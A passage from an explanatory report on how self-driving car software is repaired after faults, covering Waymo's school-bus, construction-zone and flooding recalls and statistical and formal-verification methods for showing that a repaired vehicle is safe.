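The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then has been much longer. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 40 in those nine weeks and 60 in 30 school weeks afterwards. The weekly number would have fallen by 55 per cent, from 4.4 to 2. If the fleet had also grown and met twice as many stopped buses each week, the failure rate per stopped bus would have fallen by more than three-quarters. But if the 60 later incidents had happened within ten weeks, the weekly number would have risen to six.

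NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Even the total number of incidents is confidential in the public notice of the recall query, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders can't calculate the incident rate before or after the fix.

Counting miles driven is a poor substitute for counting encounters. Waymo's 12 citations came within about seven weeks, during which its cars drove roughly 14 million miles, a rate of about one citation per 1.2 million miles. That rate would improve greatly in July, when most schools are closed, even if the software were not repaired.

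Waymo's own evidence has similar gaps. The eight months without a citation include the summer holidays, and cars can pass a school bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first event Waymo traced to the fault. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation. The bus in the January incident had cameras for this purpose, but a bus without them might have left no record. The counts differ even in Austin, where the district documented 19 violations but the NHTSA notice lists eight citations.

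Comparisons with human drivers also don't show whether the update reduced the failure rate of Waymo's cars. Austin's schools reported thousands of illegal passes in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But human drivers met far more school buses than Waymo's cars did. Even if Waymo's cars had a lower failure rate than people, that could have been true before the update.

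### The construction-zone fix

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described two groups of incidents that led to the construction-zone recall. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars notice and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. They had either not recognised the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

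A fix for the signs in Phoenix would not necessarily have helped with the cones in California. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

According to the amended report that NHTSA published in July, Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, about five weeks after the second restriction. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them priority over other freeway hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and give cars more remote assistance if they entered a construction zone.

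In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said that three of them had driven into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, in the Bay Area, on separate occasions, and that a fourth had tried to get past a highway patrol car controlling traffic. Within days Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. One concerned closed freeway lanes and the other intersections where people direct traffic.

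Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. The Machine Record cites 3,871 vehicles, but that is also the number in the June recall, so the two may have been confused. Waymo said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The company had no final fix by the end of November and was keeping its cars off freeways.

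A second recall for a very similar error suggests that the June repair was incomplete, though it may still have made the error rarer. To find out, Waymo would have to compare how often its cars entered the closed lanes they came across before and after the update.

### Zoox and Tesla

Zoox's cars sometimes braked hard unnecessarily, which led to rear-end collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, and by 7 November Zoox had released an update to all affected vehicles. NHTSA closed the case on 31 March 2025, citing data that included Zoox's own evidence that the update had resolved the hard braking. Cars brake on every trip, so a few months of driving probably provided much more evidence about this fix than it would about fixes for stopped school buses or closed freeway lanes.

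In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needs a person to supervise it, did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. A software update added warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, citing crashes in cars that had received the update. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it.

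Tesla's update was meant to change how people supervised the system, not how it drove, so it provides little evidence about repairing a driving network. It does show that installing an update in every car is not always enough. A robotaxi company avoids the opt-in problem because it controls the software in all its cars, although Waymo's remote assistants can still make mistakes.

### What Waymo has not disclosed

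Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank on NHTSA's report form for the school-bus and construction-zone recalls. Waymo's descriptions don't show whether the fault lay in a neural network, or whether engineers retrained a network, changed a rule or did something else.

Waymo uses a neural network to predict what other road users will do, so the August 2025 change that caused the school-bus fault may well have involved one. The fix sounds more like a change of priorities, similar to how ARIEL reordered a driving system's rules, but engineers could also have made it by retraining a planner. For construction zones, better recognition suggests retraining, while slowing down when the car may be in one could be a simple rule.

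Without this information, nobody outside the company can tell which repair methods have worked or failed in its fleet. Waymo also combined each fix with other improvements, so even a clear fall in school-bus incidents might be due to one of those, or to better training for remote assistants.

### Keeping cars away from the problem

While developers prepare a repair, they can keep their cars out of the situations that cause the failure. Waymo did this on 20 April 2026, within a day of an empty car detecting floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit, slowing down and driving into it. The company used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It reported this as an interim remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA still required an amended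 report describing the final remedy.

Such a restriction works even if engineers don't yet know what is wrong, and it leaves the driving software unchanged. Its main drawback is lost service. Engineers must also be able to predict where or when the failure could happen, which is easy for freeways because they are on the map, but harder for floods because they depend on the weather.

School buses can stop on almost any street, but they run at predictable times. Austin's school district asked Waymo not to drive while students were being picked up and dropped off. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka of NHTSA asked whether the company would comply. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The January incident happened at 7:55 a.m.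 while students were boarding, so the requested restriction would probably have prevented it.

A restriction can also make a repair look better than it is. Cars that stay off freeways can't enter freeway construction zones, so the weeks without freeway driving in May and June 2026 provide no evidence about the fix. A fair comparison of incidents before and after the update would have to exclude those weeks.

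## What evidence would show that a repaired vehicle is safe?

A developer who releases a repair claims that the known failure is gone and that nothing else has become worse. Engineers can test for the known failure directly because they know which situation to recreate. If the cars used to pass stopped school buses, the team needs to test the repair in many encounters with stopped school buses and count the failures.

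Regressions are harder to rule out because a repair can cause them in any kind of situation. Waymo's August 2025 update changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, and made the cars less safe around school buses. To rule out regressions, a company would also need a large sample of each kind of situation, and it can't list every kind in advance.

A repair can improve the network but make the car less safe. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) paired a driving network with a lidar-based monitor that brakes when it detects an imminent collision. They tested the pair in simulation at several stages of the network's training. Further training sometimes made the monitor less effective, because it handled the remaining dangerous situations badly.

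Suppose a network enters 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of the resulting crashes, leaving ten. Retraining cuts the dangerous situations to 40, but the monitor now prevents only 70 per cent of the crashes, leaving 12. A team that tested the network alone would report a 60 per cent improvement. The simulated network was at an early stage of training, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it would in a car with a mature network.

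### How many clean encounters are enough?

If a car fails in a share p of encounters, and encounters are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If one failure occurs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of encounters, so the company needs about 4,700 encounters.

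The car has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. A car that fails on average once in 3,000 encounters is three times better than required, but has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a failure.

For fatal crashes the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car does no worse takes

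3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. The US rate changes from year to year, and at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles the distance would be 250 million. At their autumn 2025 pace of two million miles a week, Waymo's cars would need more than two and a half years to cover 275 million miles, and the software would have to stay the same throughout. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show that automated cars are safe enough in terms of deaths and injuries.

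Companies can get results sooner by counting more common events, such as minor collisions or hard braking. If human drivers have such an event once in 100,000 miles, a company needs only 300,000 miles without one as evidence that the repaired vehicle does no worse. But a repair that reduces minor collisions doesn't necessarily reduce fatal ones.

### When the tests do not resemble the road

The 3/n rule assumes that test encounters have the same mix of conditions as real driving. Suppose that 10 per cent of stopped school buses face the car, and that the repaired car fails at 2 per cent of these and at no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.2 per cent, twice the target. In a realistic sample of 3,000 encounters, 300 of the buses face the car, and the chance of no failures is about 0.2 per cent. If the test includes only 30 such buses, the chance of no failures rises to 55 per cent.

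Tests can also leave out part of the system. A simulation of Waymo's driving software alone would not have included the remote assistant's mistake in January 2026, however many times engineers ran it.

The rule also treats the encounters as independent. If a team makes 3,000 variants of 20 recorded streets, a fault that depends on the street layout has only 20 real chances to appear. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives bounds that account for doubts about independence.

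Finally, the failure rate has to stay constant. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), simple constant-rate models suit a vehicle that does not change, operating in conditions that stay statistically the same. A repair changes the vehicle, so strictly, test driving from before the repair no longer counts.

### Can the repaired car inherit the old one's record?

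IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao argue that this discards useful evidence, since small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. It is difficult, however, to work out how much of the evidence from past use still counts after a change.

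Bayesian inference starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as test results come in. A strong prior belief greatly reduces the test driving needed. If engineers are already 90 per cent confident that a car is 100 times safer than the target for fatal crashes, they need 69 million miles without a fatal crash instead of 275 million, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022).

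Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior that assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, apply this to a new version that engineers believe is no worse than the old one. They call φ the probability that this is true, whatever the old version's failure rate was. Suppose the old version has a very long record without failures and the new one has passed n tests. The confidence that the new version's failure rate is at most p is then at least

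confidence = φ(1 − e)ⁿ / [φ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here e is a stricter failure rate the developers aimed for. In the worst case, the new version fails at rate e with probability φ, and otherwise at a rate just above p.

Suppose a team has repaired how its cars behave around school buses and wants to show that they still handle stop signs, where the old version had a very long clean record. The target failure rate p is one in 1,000, the stricter rate e is one in 10,000, and the team is 90 per cent sure that the repair did no harm at stop signs. Its confidence that the new version meets the target is 90 per cent before any new tests, and rises to 95 per cent after the cars handle 830 stop signs without a failure. Without the old record, a team that gave the new version a 50 per cent chance of meeting e would need 3,270 stop signs without a failure to reach 95 per cent.

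The old record can't support the claim about school buses, because the formula requires a record without failures and the old version failed around them. The company needs new evidence that the known failure is gone. Inheriting the old record can only help to show that other behaviour has not become worse.

The result also depends heavily on φ. If φ is 50 per cent, the team in the example needs all 3,270 clean stop signs again. Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ on how often similar fixes have made systems less reliable. For retrained driving networks, that history might not be encouraging, because none of the updates in Li's main comparison measurably improved on the original planner.

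Confidence in the new version also depends on exactly what engineers believe about how it compares with the old one. Suppose they know only that their new process usually produces better versions than their old process did. More failure-free driving by the old version can then reduce confidence in the new one, because an exceptionally good predecessor is hard to match. In one example that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues discuss, confidence starts to fall after about 500 million failure-free tasks by the old version.

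Even when there is good reason to believe that a change has not made a car more dangerous, earlier driving evidence can replace only a small amount of new testing. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates for future work.

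### Reusing a proof

A proof about the old network doesn't automatically hold for the repaired one, and redoing the proof from scratch can take a long time. In Lu's experiments, each pass over the underwater vehicle's controller took 200 hours of computing. Incremental verification is meant to save time by reusing parts of the earlier proof.

Many verifiers first calculate rough bounds on a network's output over a range of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the network meets the requirement, the verifier picks a neuron and treats the cases where it is on and off separately. It keeps splitting until it has settled every case or found an input that breaks the requirement. The splits form a tree, and much of the work is in choosing good splits.

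*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a program that saves this tree, removes splits that helped little and starts the new proof from the rest. In the best case, IVAN cut a proof from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The average speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The changed networks in these tests had the same weights as the originals, stored less precisely, so the changes were smaller than those made in many repairs.

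If only the last layer changes, a simple formula gives the largest change for which the old tree is certain to be enough. For a requirement on a single output, it is

largest change = proven margin / largest input to the last layer

In the formula, the size of the weight change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the size of the input is calculated the same way. Suppose a proof shows that a car always brakes at least 0.6 metres per second squared harder than required, and the size of the input to the last layer never exceeds 3. The weights can then change by up to 0.2 and the car will still brake as hard as required. The patch in the earlier example changed two weights by −0.1 and −1.6, which is a change of size 1.6, approximately. With the same inputs, the old proof would have needed a margin of about 4.8 metres per second squared to cover it.

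Beyond that limit, IVAN can still reuse the tree, but it may have to add splits. The team tested this by randomly changing every weight in five image classifiers. With changes of 2 per cent, IVAN was 1.3 to 2 times as fast as starting again. With changes of 10 per cent, it was slower on four of the five, because the old splits no longer suited the new network.

Fine-tuning can change a network little enough for developers to reuse its earlier safety proof. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) studies automated-driving networks fine-tuned in very small steps, and reports new proofs that took as little as 0.16 per cent of the time needed for the original ones. Developers can also prepare for later changes. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) describes verifying a network for all weights within given ranges. Updates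 inside those ranges need no new proof, but wider ranges make the requirement harder to prove.

Speed gains also vary between networks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a related method that reuses parts of one proof for other questions about the same image classifier. This method is very unlikely to save time in some cases. Their improved version was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the previous one.

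Like the repair proofs, these proofs cover a network's outputs, not a whole drive. The table shows which repairs can use an old record or proof.

| Repair | Inheriting the old record | Reusing an old proof |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and fine-tuning | Weak, because any behaviour may change | Possible for small networks and very small changes |
| Weight patch | Stronger if a proof protects correct behaviour, as REASSURE's does for single outputs | Best for small changes to the last layer |
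| Search-based repair | Weak, because tests protect only the cases they include | Possible if the search changes the weights only slightly |
| Adapter with a gate | Good for drives in which the gate stays closed | The old proof holds while the gate is closed |
| Shield | Strong if it can only prevent failures | The network's proof still holds, but the shield needs its own |

A gate lets engineers focus most of their new testing on the scenarios where it opens. In Guan and Li's experiment, the gate stayed closed in about 94 per cent of the scenarios that were already safe.

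Salako and colleagues use an added safety monitor as an example of a change that should never make a system less safe, since the new system can fail only where the old one did. This is less certain for a car, because an unnecessary emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

### What rules and standards ask for

The main standards require a documented safety argument, not a set number of incident-free miles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but isn't capable enough, for example when a network misreads a scene. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and requires developers to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A repair that removes a known hazardous scenario can add an unknown one if it causes a regression that goes undetected. Developers set their own criteria for acceptable remaining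 risk.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their training data, testing and monitoring after release. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence. Bishop and colleagues note that developers have to keep updating the safety case with feedback from operation. After a repair, they therefore have to check which parts of the argument still hold.

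UN Regulation 156, which is legally binding in the European Union and other countries that apply it, requires manufacturers to have an approved system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, they must assess whether it affects safety or any function that the vehicle's type approval covers. If it affects an approved function, they may need to extend the approval or get a new one. The regulation doesn't specify how to test a retrained network.

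The UN has also drafted rules for automated driving systems as a whole and plans to adopt them in 2026. The draft combines a safety case, track and road tests, monitoring of vehicles in service, and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management.

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars without type approval, so Waymo could finish rolling out its school-bus fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

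### How companies re-test

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a large carmaker. A few of the practitioners listed 12 open questions about testing automated driving and rated their importance from 1 to 5. The question of how to reuse safety evidence across rapid retraining and over-the-air updates scored 3.8, and how far to trust simulators scored 4.2. Two questions about end-to-end systems scored highest, at 4.4: how their design affects testing, and how to argue that the testing is complete. The researchers found only one study relevant to the question about completeness.

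Many of the company's test scenarios come from recorded drives, which its engineers can't freely search or change. They can use these recordings to compare two versions of the software on identical input, but they still need closed-loop tests to see what happens as a result of each version's driving.

CoCoMagic, one of the methods Song and colleagues presented, searches for scenarios in which two versions of a driving system behave most differently. The practitioners said it could support their regression testing. They also valued scenarios that a car can only just handle, because differences between versions show up most clearly near the limits of safety.

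The 3/n rule also applies to regression suites, which are fixed sets of scenarios that engineers rerun after every change. Suppose the old version fails in one scenario in 1,000 and the repair fixes half of these failures. The repair makes the car better overall only if it breaks fewer than one scenario in 2,000. Showing this takes about 6,000 scenarios without a regression. The scenarios also have to be new to the developers, because a team that has used a suite to choose among candidate repairs will have picked one that does well on it.

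For rarer failures, the company's engineers use techniques similar to subset simulation, which estimates a small probability in steps. Under the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Subset simulation instead finds the most dangerous tenth of runs, generates more runs like those, and repeats. Four such steps reach one in 10,000, and each may need only a few hundred runs. The practitioners warned that the approach becomes difficult when scenarios have many adjustable features.

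After simulation, companies can release a repair in stages. Bishop and colleagues calculate how far past driving without accidents justifies more driving. Suppose a team is 92 per cent sure that its software has no fault that could cause an accident. In the worst case, the remaining 8 per cent stands for a fault that had about a 70 per cent chance of staying hidden so far. If the cars now drive five times as far again, the total distance is six times the original, and the fault's chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent. Given no accident so far, the chance of none in the next stage is

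(0.92 + 0.08 × 0.12) / (0.92 + 0.08 × 0.7) ≈ 95%

If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports 95 per cent confidence in five more clean years. If the company keeps adding cars at a steady rate, the fleet will drive the same distance in about 17 months, so the confidence covers only that period.

Such high confidence that a system has no dangerous fault may be reasonable for a simple vehicle in a mine or factory, but Bishop's team does not expect it for a robotaxi on public roads. They recommend the calculation for robotaxis only in the early period of operation. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, or that the company can show each update is no worse than the last. They warn that repeated attempts to remove faults from a learned system may make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.
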